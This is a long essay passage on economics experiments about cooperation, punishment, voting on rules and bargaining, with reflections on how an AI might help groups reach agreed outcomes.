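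The groups that defaulted don't seem to have done so because they ran out of money. The lender rescheduled loans for groups that couldn't pay, and groups that defaulted had rarely touched their emergency savings. In interviews, borrowers described groups that had coped with a house fire or a theft, and groups with an uncooperative member that kept struggling to repay. The researchers also measured how soon a group paid anything at all and found much the same pattern.

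The researchers conclude that people's effort and motivation fade. In 73 interviews, borrowers and staff described members as "relaxed", "stubborn" and "tired of paying". Before each new loan, staff reminded the group of its responsibilities and of what would happen if it failed, which seems to have revived members' motivation for a while.

The evidence for fading effort is good, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. Borrowers have just received cash when a loan restarts, which could help with even a small first payment. Some of those who paid less probably chose to free ride on partners who would cover for them. Their partners noticed, and Sabin and colleagues think this may have made the partners less willing to pay, as conditional cooperators would be. Andreoni's students are also unlikely to have grown tired of giving away tokens in under an hour. Contributions may well decline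 for different reasons in the laboratory and in Sierra Leone, although the graphs look alike.

If effort fades, a missed payment in the tenth month is weak evidence of what a borrower wants. Many of these borrowers still wanted the next loan. Sabin and colleagues suggest automatic payments and planned fresh starts, and an AI could provide both. On the day of the loan, each borrower might tell it to pay their share every month unless they cancel. The AI would then be following a choice the borrower actually made, when the consequences were clear to them.

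It would be riskier for the AI to insist on the payment after the borrower had cancelled. One client complained that other members preferred to spend their money on clothes. That may be a lapse they will regret, or they may have decided they would rather have the clothes than another loan. Their partners aren't neutral judges, because they have to cover for them.

### Paying to punish others

Fehr and Gächter added a second stage to the token game. After seeing what each member had given, players could pay to reduce another member's income. A selfish player would never do this in the last round, or in a group about to break up. Players still punished others, mostly those who had given little, and contributions rose. In groups that stayed together, most players were giving everything by the end, whereas contributions fell to a low level without punishment.

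An AI can learn more about what players want if it looks at whom they punish as well as what they contribute. A player who keeps their own tokens might not care what the group does, but one who contributes and then pays to punish a free rider, with nothing to gain from it later, evidently wants other people to contribute too. That is some evidence that the player wants a rule that binds everybody, though the punishment could also come from plain anger.

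Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, in *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (2011), combined 187 results from experiments on rewards and punishments. Punishment raised cooperation by 0.70 standard deviations and rewards by 0.51, a difference that could be due to chance. Punishment worked better when the same people kept meeting. It made no difference whether the punishment came from fellow players or from an authority. Balliet and colleagues had predicted that it would work better coming from fellow players, because people would trust their equals' motives more. The result gives some support both to Hobbes, who argued for enforcement by an authority, and to Ostrom, who argued that groups can enforce their own rules, at least for small groups in laboratories.

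Criticism is cheaper than punishment, but its effect doesn't seem to last. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2024), in *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, had 224 students play 40 rounds in groups of four. In some groups, players could pay to cut each other's earnings, and contributions kept rising. In others, they could only send points expressing disapproval, and contributions rose until the seventh round, then fell until they were no higher than in groups with no way to respond. The players had apparently learned that disapproval would not lead to a penalty. By contrast, Valencia's farmers paid only tiny fines but knew that heavier penalties could come later.

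Punishment can go wrong when people use it against cooperators. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) had students in 16 cities play ten rounds of the token game with the same partners. Players could spend a token to take three from someone else. In Boston, Copenhagen and several other cities, players mostly punished people who had given less than they had themselves. In Athens, Muscat and some others, they also often punished people who had given at least as much. Revenge is a likely motive, since a free rider could guess who had punished them in the previous round.

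When players could punish each other, those in Boston gave about 18 of their 20 tokens on average, while those in Athens gave about 6. People punished generous players more in countries where the rule of law was weaker and where people disapproved less of acts such as dodging taxes. The participants were students, so they may not represent their countries well, but the results make it hard to assume that people who punish others always want more cooperation.

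### Punishment works better when people can talk

Even punishment that raises contributions can leave a group worse off. In one of the largest experiments so far, the chance to punish raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025, *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*). In the token game, that would be an extra 1.4 tokens from each player, or 5.6 in all. Each extra token adds 0.6 to the group's total, so the group would gain about 3.4 tokens a round. In the version that Herrmann and colleagues used, a single act of punishment destroys at least 4 tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target, so one such act per round would use up the whole gain.

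Most earlier experiments changed one or two features of the game at a time. Alsobay and colleagues varied 14 at once, including the size of the group, the number of rounds, the return on each token and whether players could chat. They ran 360 versions with 7,100 people recruited online, pairing each version that allowed punishment with an otherwise identical one that didn't. To compare the versions, they scored each group's earnings on a scale where 0 is what the group would earn if nobody gave anything and 1 is what it would earn if everybody gave everything.

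| | Score without punishment | Score with punishment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average, first wave | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Average, second wave | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Where punishment did most harm, second wave | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Where punishment helped most, second wave | 0.63 | 0.81 |

In the first wave, which tried many versions of the game once each, punishment's effect on earnings ranged from a 44% loss to a 43% gain. In the second, which repeated 20 pairs of games about ten times each, it ranged from a 44% loss to a 29% gain. The true range is probably narrower, because the most extreme of many noisy results are usually partly due to luck. Alsobay and colleagues estimate that real differences between the games explain a little over a third of the variation. That is still enough that asking whether punishment works makes little sense without describing the group.

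Whether players could chat was by far the best predictor of whether punishment would help. Removing that information from the statistical model raised its errors by 60%, more than three times the increase from removing any other feature. Longer games made punishment more useful only if players could talk. The cost of punishing and the size of the penalty hardly mattered, though researchers have studied both a great deal. Talking may help because a group can agree on what everyone should give and whom to punish, so that members don't all punish the same person or take revenge on each other. The experiment only turned chat on or off, so it doesn't show which of these matters most.

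Where the tokens started also mattered. In some versions they were already in the common project, and players could take theirs out. The payoffs were the same as when players held the tokens and chose whether to give them. Starting the tokens in the project made punishment more useful when players could withdraw any amount, but less useful when they had to leave everything in or take everything out. An AI that holds people's tokens has to start them somewhere, so it can influence the result even if it only follows instructions afterwards.

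Alsobay and colleagues asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to forecast how groups in the second wave would do with punishment. The academics did no better than the public, and nobody in either group beat the statistical model. Someone designing penalties for an AI to enforce should therefore test them on a small scale first, and let the people who will face them talk to each other.

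## Whether people choose cooperative rules when they are asked

People could vote on a penalty before an AI enforces it on them. An AI that follows the agreed outcome expects them to vote yes whenever the penalty would give everyone a higher payoff. Mill's workers would vote for their nine-hour day, but in laboratory experiments, people who can vote to end a prisoner's dilemma often vote to keep it.

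### A tax that most students voted down

The best-known experiment is in *The demand for bad policy when voters underappreciate equilibrium effects* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster, 2017). It involved 768 students at Berkeley and Brown, and used two games for two players. The first is a prisoner's dilemma, and the second is the same game with a tax of 1 point on cooperating and 4 points on defecting. Three points were worth a dollar.

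| What the two players do | Your points without the tax | Your points with the tax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperate | 9 | 8 |
| You cooperate, the other defects | 3 | 2 |
| You defect, the other cooperates | 11 | 7 |
| Both defect | 5 | 1 |

The tax lowers every number in the table, but it also makes cooperating the dominant strategy. Cooperating now earns 8 instead of 7 if the other player cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if the other player defects. Two players who follow their dominant strategies earn 5 each without the tax and 8 each with it. If both kept defecting, the tax would lower each player's earnings by 4 points. A player who switches to cooperating gets 1 of those points back, and the other player's switch adds 6 more, which is nearly all of the benefit.

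Most students played the dilemma five times, each time with a different partner. They then joined new groups of six for five more rounds. In some groups a computer picked the game at random. In others the members voted, and either the majority decided or the computer used one randomly selected member's vote.

The tax worked as the theory predicts. Students who started with the dilemma and then had their game picked by the computer cooperated 92% of the time with the tax and 16% without it. Players in groups that chose their own game averaged 7.74 points a round with the tax and 5.90 without it. Yet 53.6% of the 528 voters chose the dilemma without the tax, and the share ranged from 50% to 61% in different versions of the experiment.

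A dislike of change doesn't explain this result, because half of the students who began with the taxed game voted to leave it for the dilemma. These students' instructions described the difference between the games as a subsidy and never mentioned a tax, so a dislike of the word "tax" doesn't explain it either.

### What the voters expected

After voting but before hearing the result, students in most versions estimated how often others would cooperate in each game, and earned more for accurate estimates. Those who had started with the dilemma expected the tax to raise cooperation by 35 percentage points on average, but the actual increase was 76 points. They overestimated cooperation without the tax and underestimated it with the tax.

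That error is big enough to change a sensible person's vote. Suppose you would defect without the tax and cooperate with it. If the other player cooperates with probability p without the tax and q with it, you expect 5 + 6p points in the dilemma and 2 + 6q in the taxed game. You do better with the tax only if q is more than 0.5 higher than p. A difference of 0.35 is too small, so many of the students who voted no were choosing well, given what they believed.

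People might also invent beliefs to justify a vote they have already cast. To check this, Dal Bó and colleagues ran another experiment, in which they changed the beliefs of 192 students before the vote. Each student would play against a computer that cooperated as often as certain earlier groups had, and the student's own moves were fixed in advance. Half the students saw results from one group with the tax and one without it, both of which had cooperated 50% of the time. The other half saw results from groups that had cooperated 83% of the time with the tax and 17% without it. The dilemma, which was the game without the tax, got 76% of the votes in the first half and 42% in the second.

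All the figures the students saw were true, but the researchers moved the vote by 34 percentage points by choosing which past groups to show. An AI that briefs people before a vote could sway it in the same way, so it should show them the results from every comparable group, or at least tell them how it chose which results to show.

Some students may also have failed to foresee their own behaviour. A rough estimate from a statistical model of the votes suggests that about a third of them expected to repeat their choice from the last round even if the game changed.

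Dertwinkel-Kalt, Eulenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Erroneous Beliefs Impede the Implementation of Cooperation-Inducing Mechanisms*, found the same pattern in online public goods games. Participants read the rules of two games, one with a mechanism to make people cooperate and one without. They were too optimistic about the game without the mechanism and too pessimistic about the game with it, and most preferred the game without it. When the researchers told participants what people had earned in each game, a majority preferred the one with the mechanism.

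In experiments like these, people often vote against the rule because they wrongly predict what others will do. If an AI treated those votes as settled preferences, the group would remain in a dilemma because its members had underestimated each other. But the same evidence weakens the case for overruling the voters, because many people change their minds when given the facts.

### When voting no is the right answer

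The pessimists are sometimes right. In *Cognitive Abilities and the Demand for Bad Policy*, Nunnari, Proto and Rustichini (2025) gave 701 people in Britain the same choice between these two games. The participants first took an intelligence test with 18 visual puzzles. Each then chose a game twice, once to play against someone who had solved only 3 puzzles and once against someone who had solved 15. The opponents had made their moves in earlier sessions.

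People who did well on the test were more likely to choose the tax, but only when they faced a high-scoring opponent. The opponents' actual behaviour shows that this was sensible:

| Opponent's score | Cooperated without the tax | Cooperated with the tax | Most a player could expect without the tax | Most a player could expect with the tax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 out of 18 | 57% | 87% | 8.4 points | 7.2 points |
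| 15 out of 18 | 26% | 100% | 6.6 points | 8.0 points |

Low scorers often cooperated in the dilemma, where cooperating lost them points, so a player who defected against them did very well. That player would not be mistaken to vote against the tax, but the whole group would not share the preference. In an ordinary group, the vote would be a way to keep taking advantage of people who may not understand the game.

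The tax would have done little even for a group made up entirely of people like the low scorers. At these rates of cooperation, they would average 7.3 points each without it and 7.1 with it, because they already cooperate more than half the time, and about one in eight would still defect under the tax and be taxed 4 points. An AI that worked out the agreed outcome from the payoff table alone would still recommend the tax, because it would assume that everyone follows their dominant strategy.

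That calculation depends on the tax money disappearing, which is an odd feature of these games. If the group got it back in equal shares, the low scorers would average about 8.5 points with the tax. Real governments spend or return what they collect, so the experiments probably make the choice look harder than it has to be. People may still doubt that they will get the money back.

Nunnari and colleagues also asked 974 people in Britain about a carbon tax whose revenue would go back to households in equal payments. Car owners' support was about a quarter of a standard deviation higher when they imagined that eight in ten citizens thought the tax would make them drive less than when they imagined that only two in ten did. Car owners also said they would be more willing to drive less if others did. The situations were imagined, but the answers fit what conditional cooperators do in the laboratory.

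### A rule that pessimists can accept

If people reject a good rule because they expect others to ignore it, one option is to change the rule instead of their minds. *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy* (Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti, 2026) tested this in a laboratory in Valencia, using neutral wording that avoided words such as "tax" or "prize". When offered the original tax, 72.5% of participants voted to keep the dilemma, a larger majority than in the American experiment.

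Another group could vote for a rule that rewards people who cooperate alone. It leaves the payoffs at 9 each if both players cooperate and 5 each if both defect, but swaps the other two, so a lone cooperator gets 11 and a lone defector gets 3. Someone who plans to cooperate and expects the other player to defect would earn 2 under the tax but 11 under this rule. Only 30% of participants voted to keep the dilemma.

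Once both players cooperate, nobody collects the reward. Some countries use a similar idea for organ donation, moving registered donors up the waiting list if they need an organ. A person who doubts that anyone else will register then has an extra reason to register. Tabarrok's contract for the flood barrier also pays people who pledge when others don't, so it should appeal to pessimists for the same reason.

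The new rule was also attractive because it dropped the tax, so players who expected everyone to keep defecting had nothing to lose by voting for it. When a third version kept the tax and added a smaller reward, 58% of participants still chose the dilemma. Many people who voted for the dilemma also expected far too much cooperation in it, even after playing it five times, and a reward for cooperating alone doesn't correct that mistake.

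An AI that drafts agreements could use this design wherever it can check who has cooperated. In the fishery with four users, it might promise anyone who keeps to the limit a share of the deposits that cheats forfeit. That would help persuade a fisher who expects the others to cheat, provided the others have paid deposits.

### Trying the rule first

Experience changes votes too. In one version of the American experiment, students voted again before each of the last five rounds. Support for the dilemma fell from 51% to 28%. Because the majority decided in each group, the share of students who played the dilemma fell faster, from 45% to 10%.

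Most of the students who still voted for the dilemma in the last round had tried the taxed game, and most of those had met enough cooperation in it to make the tax worth having. Some may not have realized this, or may have hoped to earn 11 points by defecting against a cooperator. We can't tell which from their votes alone.

People can also learn by watching another group. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published an experiment in 2006 in which 84 students played a public goods game for 30 rounds. Before each round, every student chose between a group whose members could pay to punish or reward each other and a group where they couldn't. About a third joined the group with sanctions at first. By the end, more than nine in ten belonged to it and nearly all of them contributed everything they could, while contributions in the other group had fallen almost to zero.

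A very short trial would have been misleading, because members of the group with sanctions earned less in the early rounds, while they were still paying to punish free riders. Unlike the American voters, the students could also see what people in both groups were doing and earning. Each student could switch to the other group's rules without persuading anyone else, which people who share an aquifer or a street usually can't do.

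Voters can also learn to avoid the worst kinds of punishment. Arhan Ertan, Talbot Page and Louis Putterman (2009) let groups decide by vote whom their members could punish. No group ever allowed punishment of people who gave more than average. Most groups eventually allowed punishment of people who gave less, and contributions in those groups rose.

In a well-known trial outside the laboratory, Stockholm charged drivers to enter or leave the inner city from January to July 2006. About a third of residents had supported the charge beforehand. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth, and in a referendum that September just over half of the city's voters backed the charge. The government made it permanent in 2007, and support later rose to around two-thirds. Edinburgh held a vote in 2005 without a trial, and about three-quarters of voters voted against a charge.

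Politicians had to impose Stockholm's congestion charge trial against the wishes of most residents. Many of the drivers who paid also had no vote that counted towards the decision. Several neighbouring municipalities held their own votes, and most rejected the charge, but the government followed the city's result.

Evidence from Gothenburg, which introduced a charge in 2013, makes it less certain that Stockholm's residents had made a bad forecast and the trial corrected it. Support rose in Gothenburg too, though 57% still voted against the charge in a 2014 referendum. Politicians kept it anyway. Maria Börjesson, Jonas Eliasson and Carl Hamilton surveyed residents before and after the charge began. They found that people's beliefs about its effects had hardly changed, and concluded that most of the extra support came from a preference for whatever is already in place.

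A rise in support after a trial can therefore mean that people have learned something, or only that they have got used to the rule. An AI running a trial could find out more by first asking people how many others they expect to comply, and whether they would want the rule if 90% did. A trial can settle the doubts of someone who expects 20% to comply but would welcome the rule at 90%. If someone expects 90% to comply and still says no, they object to the rule itself, and the AI should ask why before the trial starts, because a month of lower heating would harm the household with the newborn baby, for example.

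A fair trial of a rule should also end unless people vote to continue it. If the rule continues by default, everyone who has merely got used to it is counted as a supporter.

### The same rule, chosen or imposed

People may cooperate less under a rule someone imposes on them than under the same rule when they have chosen it, as Ostrom's principle that users should help make the rules suggests. An AI that skips the vote because it is confident a rule is good could therefore get less cooperation than if it had let people choose that rule.

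Simply comparing groups that adopt a rule with groups that have it imposed would be misleading. Suppose that supporters of a rule cooperate 80% of the time under it and opponents 40%, wherever the rule comes from. If half of all people are supporters, random groups with an imposed rule will cooperate 60% of the time on average. A group of four that voted for the rule by three to one will cooperate 70% of the time. Its cooperation is 10 points higher only because the vote picked out a group with more supporters.

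Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman found a way round this in *Institutions and Behavior* (2010). Their players voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperator, which would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. 46% preferred to keep the dilemma, which isn't clearly a mistake, because a stag hunt can also end badly. A computer then randomly selected whether the votes would count. If they didn't, it also randomly selected whether to introduce the fine. Players learned whether the fine applied and whether the vote or the computer had determined this.

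The experimenters knew how each person had voted, so they could compare supporters of the fine who got it through a vote with supporters who got it from the computer. The two groups were the same kind of people and faced the same payoffs, but those who got the fine through a vote cooperated more.

This is good evidence that the way a group gets its rule can matter. It doesn't prove that people value having a say, because players also learn from the result of a vote. If the majority voted for the fine, a player learns that most of the others probably want to cooperate, and in a stag hunt that can be enough to persuade the player to cooperate too.

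Later experiments point towards this explanation. Carlo Gallier, in *Democracy and compliance in public goods games* (2020), separated the effect of voting itself from the effects of who had voted for the rule and what the result revealed. People gave more under a rule they had chosen, but voting itself added nothing once he allowed for the other two effects. Dal Bó, Foster and Kenju Kamei (2024) confirmed the original finding with a simpler method, which weights supporters and opponents by their share of the whole population. They found no such effect in a new experiment where people worked at a task and their pay didn't depend on anyone else's effort, so knowing what others wanted would not have helped them.

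If the benefit comes mostly from this news, an AI might provide it without a formal vote by privately asking everyone whether they support the rule and announcing how many do. It would have to ask them, because if it had only inferred their agreement, it would have no supporters to count and announcing a number would be lying.

### When a fine replaces goodwill

An outside rule can make things worse. Juan Camilo Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis (2000), in *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*, ran a game with villagers in rural Colombia. The villagers decided how much time to spend gathering firewood from a forest, knowing that too much cutting would spoil their shared water supply. With no rule, they spent less time gathering than selfish players would. Some groups could then talk between rounds, while others were given an official limit, enforced by occasional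 inspections and a modest fine.

Standard theory predicted that the limit would help. Villagers cut less at first, but soon drifted towards the choices that earned each of them the most, and ended up doing much worse than the groups that could talk. The rule seems to have weakened their concern for each other, and the inspections were too rare to restrain them instead.

A case from Israel looks similar. When some day-care centres in Haifa began fining parents who collected their children late, the number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, who ran the study, suggested that parents had come to see the fine as the price of a service.

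Weak fines don't always have this effect. Carlos Rodriguez-Sickert, Ricardo Andrés Guzmán and Cardenas (2008) found that even low fines kept cooperation steady in another game about a shared resource. They thought a small penalty stopped people from retaliating against each other's violations. In groups that voted against a fine, cooperation rose for a while and then fell. These groups may have felt that refusing the fine committed them to behave well without it, and cooperation may have fallen because some members broke that commitment.

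Crowding out is therefore a risk, but it doesn't always happen. It is probably most likely when a rule is too weak to work by itself and signals distrust of the people it covers. Valencia's small fines may avoid this problem because the farmers elect the people who impose them.

The danger also depends on how much an AI controls. If it holds all four players' tokens and puts them in the project, the players' goodwill makes no difference to the total. On the street with the shared electricity cable, the AI controls only the heating. If it turns the heating down by a fifth in every home without asking, residents who resent the decision can plug in electric heaters, which run off the same cable.

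## Whether there is one outcome people would agree on

In most of those voting experiments, people chose between one cooperative rule and none. Groups outside the laboratory usually have many possible rules. All of them are better for everyone than having none, but each favours different people. The residents who share the electricity cable might all accept a limit on heating and still disagree about whose heating to turn down. An AI that serves the outcome people would agree on may have to choose among several such outcomes, and its choice affects who gains the most.

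### Two villages and a canal

Suppose two villages can dig a canal that will bring them 100 hours of water a week. An hour of water is worth 1 to the upper village but only 0.5 to the lower one, which has poorer soil. Neither can dig the canal alone, so without a deal both get nothing. If the upper village gains u₁ and the lower one u₂, any split with

u₁/100 + u₂/50 = 1

is possible. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, compares the main rules that economists have proposed for such cases. Three of them give:

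| Rule | Hours for the upper village | Hours for the lower village | Upper village's gain | Lower village's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest product of gains (Nash) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Equal gains | 33.3 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Largest total | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

All three results are Pareto improvements on having no canal, although the lower village has no reason to dig if it gets no water. Moving from any of them to another makes one village worse off. An AI that picks one is therefore deciding how to divide the benefits, even if it is only trying to find a deal that helps everyone.

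Nash (1950) argued for the first rule in *The Bargaining Problem*. He held that a deal should waste no possible gain, that parties in identical positions should gain equally, and that changing the units for one party's gains shouldn't change the deal. These conditions settle the villages' case. If we count the lower village's gains in half-units, each village can gain anything from 0 to 100, so their positions are identical and each should gain 50. For the lower village, that is 25 in the original units.

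Nash's last condition is that if people would choose a certain deal from a long list, they should still choose it from a shorter list that includes it. Suppose the lower village has small fields and can use at most 50 hours of water. Nash's rule still gives each village 50 hours. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky objected to this condition in 1975 and proposed that each party should get the same fraction of its largest possible gain. The upper village could gain at most 100 and the lower one now only 25, so each gets two-thirds of its maximum, or 66.7 and 16.7. Without the limit on the lower village's water use, their rule gives the same result as Nash's. The equal gains rule works badly with the limit, because each village gains only 25 and 25 hours of water go unused.

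Unlike Nash's rule, equalizing gains or maximizing their total requires the AI to compare what water is worth in the two villages. Using money as the measure makes this easy, but an hour of water that earns the lower village half as much as the other might still matter more there if it keeps people from going hungry.

Money can also remove much of the conflict. If the villages can pay each other, the upper village can take all the water, earn 100 and pay the lower village 50. Each then gains 50, so the total is as large as possible and is split equally. Nash's rule gives the same result. As Nash noted, this works when money is a good measure of what each side wants. The lower village must also trust that the payments will continue after it has helped dig the canal.

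The token game has no such conflict, because its four players are in identical positions and all these rules lead to 32 tokens each. The choice of rule matters more when people differ in what they need or can offer, as they do in most real groups.

### What each village can fall back on

Bargaining also depends on the disagreement point, which was zero for both villages. It would change if the upper village's people could earn 40 at a quarry instead of digging, or if the lower village had an old ditch worth 20 that the canal would replace.

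| Upper village's fallback | Lower village's fallback | Result under Nash's rule | Result under equal gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 50 and 25 | 33.3 and 33.3 |
| 40 | 0 | 70 and 15 | 60 and 20 |
| 0 | 20 | 30 and 35 | 20 and 40 |

The canal carries the same amount of water in every row, but the village that needs the deal less gets more of it. The rule of choosing the largest total ignores what each village would have without a deal, so it would still give the upper village everything. If the lower village has the ditch, it would then be 20 worse off than with no deal.

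A threat can also determine a fallback. If the upper village can block the old ditch, it might threaten to do so unless the two villages reach an agreement. That lowers the lower village's fallback from 20 to 0. Nash's rule then gives the upper village 50 instead of 30 and the lower village 25 instead of 35, even though the ditch is never blocked. An AI that wants to avoid rewarding threats has to decide what each village is entitled to if the talks fail, which is a question about rights that bargaining theory doesn't answer.

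Fear of ending up with nothing also weakens a bargainer. In Kıbrıs's example, a country that wants to join the European Union negotiates with it over the tariff the country may charge on EU goods. The country wants a high tariff and the EU wants none. If neither side minds risk, Nash's rule sets the tariff halfway, at 50%. If the country becomes more afraid of risk, the tariff falls to 33%. This may be a good prediction, but it is an odd way for an arbitrator to treat an anxious person. An AI that serves the agreed outcome has to decide whether it is predicting a deal or recommending a fair one.

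### One book and two readers

Respecting people's private choices can also rule out an outcome they all prefer, as in Sen's example of the prude, the other man and their one book. Sen started from matters that a majority has no business deciding, such as whether a person has pink walls or sleeps on their back. The two men rank the three possible outcomes as follows:

| | The prude's ranking | The other man's ranking |
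| --- | --- | --- |
| Best | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it |
| Middle | The prude reads it | The other man reads it |
| Worst | The other man reads it | Nobody reads it |

The prude should decide between reading the book himself and nobody reading it, and he prefers that nobody read it. The other man should likewise decide between reading it himself and nobody reading it, and he prefers to read it. But both men would rather the prude read it than the other man. These three judgements form a cycle, as Econlib also explains, so whichever outcome we choose, another is better according to one of them.

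The philosopher Allan Gibbard gave a version with two neighbours, Alice and Bob, who dislike each other. Alice loves blue and hates red, and Bob loves green and hates yellow. Each would put up with an ugly house if the other had to as well. With 4 as the best outcome and Alice's number first:

| | Bob paints his house yellow | Bob paints his house green |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice paints her house red | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
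| Alice paints her house blue | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The two owners face a prisoner's dilemma. If each chooses the colour of their own house, each gets the colour they love, though both would prefer the red and yellow houses. An AI that served the outcome they agree on would paint each house the colour its owner hates.

Nozick would let Alice and Bob sign a contract to do this. That makes the result voluntary but no more attractive, and for the book, someone would have to check what two men read at home. Another solution is to ignore what Alice wants for Bob's house and what Bob wants for hers. The economist Julian Blau showed that Sen's conflict arises only when people have such "nosy" preferences. An AI could ignore these preferences, but a wish for quiet at night is also a wish about what the neighbours do at home. Fishers who want others to catch less have a stronger claim, because the others'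 fishing reduces their own catch. The AI still has to decide which wishes count before it can work out what people would agree on.

### Reasons to exaggerate

The AI also has to learn what people want, and people may gain by misleading it. If it divides the water by equal gains, the lower village can claim that an hour is worth only 0.25 to it. It then gets 80 hours, which are really worth 40 to it, rather than a share worth 33.3. If the AI instead seeks the largest total, the lower village can get all the water by claiming that an hour is worth 2. Neither lie changes the division under Nash's rule, but a village can still claim a better fallback than it has. If the upper village claims a fallback of 60 and the lower one a fallback of 30, the AI will conclude that no deal can help them both, and nobody will dig the canal.

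*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves that this kind of failure is hard to avoid. In its model, a buyer and a seller each know privately what an object is worth to them. Either may walk away if they expect to lose, and nobody subsidises the deal. If the possible values overlap, so that neither side can be sure a trade would benefit both, no set of rules can guarantee that the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more.

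Suppose a bicycle could be worth anything from $0 to $100 to its seller and to a buyer, with every value equally likely. They name prices at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. The seller has a reason to ask for more than the bicycle is worth to them, and the buyer has a reason to offer less. In one equilibrium, the seller asks for two-thirds of their value plus $25, and the buyer offers two-thirds of theirs plus $8.33. A seller who values the bicycle at $40 then asks for about $52, and a buyer who values it at $60 offers about $48. They don't trade, although a price of $50 would have suited both. In this equilibrium, they trade only if the buyer values the bicycle at least $25 more than the seller does.

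No other voluntary, unsubsidised set of rules does better on average in this example. Under these rules, 44% of the trades that would have helped both sides don't happen. But those are the trades with the least to gain, so the loss is 16% of the possible benefit, which is real but modest for an AI trying to arrange a deal.

Faster or friendlier talks wouldn't avoid this loss. Myerson and Satterthwaite allow both sides to report in confidence to a broker, and an AI could be that broker. It would do better only if it learned what the deal was worth to each side in some other way, such as by reading their messages, which they might reasonably refuse to allow. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that the theorem depends on how people value money, and that two parties who dislike risk enough can trade efficiently. An earlier version of the paper notes that the problem shrinks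 as the number of buyers and sellers grows. The problem doesn't arise in the token game, where everyone knows what the others stand to gain.

People who share an AI can mislead it through their actions as well as their words. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that watches several people, infers what each of them wants, and acts to maximise their total benefit. Each person wants the robot to favour them, so they gain by acting as if they care about something more than they do.

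Suppose three people want a hall at 18, 20 and 22 degrees, and an AI sets it to the average of what they ask for. If they are honest, the AI picks 20. If the third person asks for 28 instead of 22, the AI picks 22, which is what they wanted. An AI that used the middle request would pick 20 either way.

The middle request works because temperature is a single scale and each person likes the hall less the further it is from their favourite setting. Gibbard proved that without such restrictions, a method that never rewards strategy must let one person choose, allow only two possible outcomes, or pick at random among methods of these two kinds.

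Fickinger and colleagues look for a way around the theorem in situations where people lose something by misleading the robot. If the robot learns from work that people first do for themselves, anyone who pretends to want something else does worse in that work. In a simple vote with three people and three options, the share of possible preferences that gave people a reason to mislead the robot fell from a third to a ninth when their own choices mattered to them as much as the robot's. In a small simulated world, however, a person had a reason to be honest only when their own work mattered about a hundred times as much as the robot's.

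This method suits work that affects only the person doing it, but it helps less in a collective action failure. A fisher who goes out every day may be doing what pays best, but the AI can't tell from that which catch limit the fisher would accept.

The same problem affects how companies train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single dishonest rater can badly distort some methods of combining these comparisons. It also proves that a method no rater can manipulate may, in the worst case, achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible average benefit, where k is the number of raters. This can happen, for example, if the method always follows one rater,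 and that rater wants the opposite of what everyone else wants.

Most groups are less divided than that. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that takes the median of the raters' estimated preferences on each feature of the answers. If there is enough data and the model can adjust each feature separately, raters gain little by lying and the result is close to the best one.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show that two simpler methods also give people no reason to lie, at least in their model. The AI can let people vote on each decision separately, or it can pick one person at random and do what they want. Exaggerating doesn't help in a vote, but only because the AI ignores how much people care, so the household with the newborn baby would get one vote on the heating, like everyone else.

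If the two villages toss a coin for all the water, the upper one has an even chance of gaining 100 and the lower one has an even chance of gaining 50. Their average gains are 50 and 25, the same as under Nash's rule, and nobody has to say what the water is worth. But the loser gets no water, so the villages would probably prefer to take turns.

### Who has a seat at the table

Suppose the canal takes water worth 30 from a third village downstream. If the villages can pay each other, the result under Nash's rule depends on the third village's position:

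| The downstream village's position | Upper village | Lower village | Downstream village |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No say and no compensation | 50 | 50 | −30 |
| Compensation for its loss, but no veto | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| A full party with a veto | 23.3 | 23.3 | 23.3 |

Leaving the downstream village out is clearly unfair, since the other two would gain partly at its expense. But a veto gives it a third of the profit from a canal it does nothing to build. Compensating the village for the damage seems the most reasonable answer here. An AI can't reach that answer just by listing everyone affected and imagining a negotiation in which each of them can refuse.

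The result also depends on whether the AI counts villages or people. Suppose the upper village has 100 people and the lower one 400, and there are no payments and no third village. If every person counts as a party, Nash's rule gives the lower village 80 hours instead of 50, and its gain rises from 25 to 40.

For a language model, the people whose preferences count may be just those the company hired to compare answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling feedback from an unrepresentative group of contractors doesn't produce society's preferences. The resulting model weighs people's wishes by a rule nobody stated. Hiring a representative group would help, but children and people in other countries would probably still have no say.

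Future people are the hardest to include. If the two villages drew their water from an aquifer, everyone now living there might agree to empty it within 40 years. Their descendants couldn't object. A realistic negotiation would leave them nothing, because they would have no bargaining power when the living can empty the aquifer without their consent.

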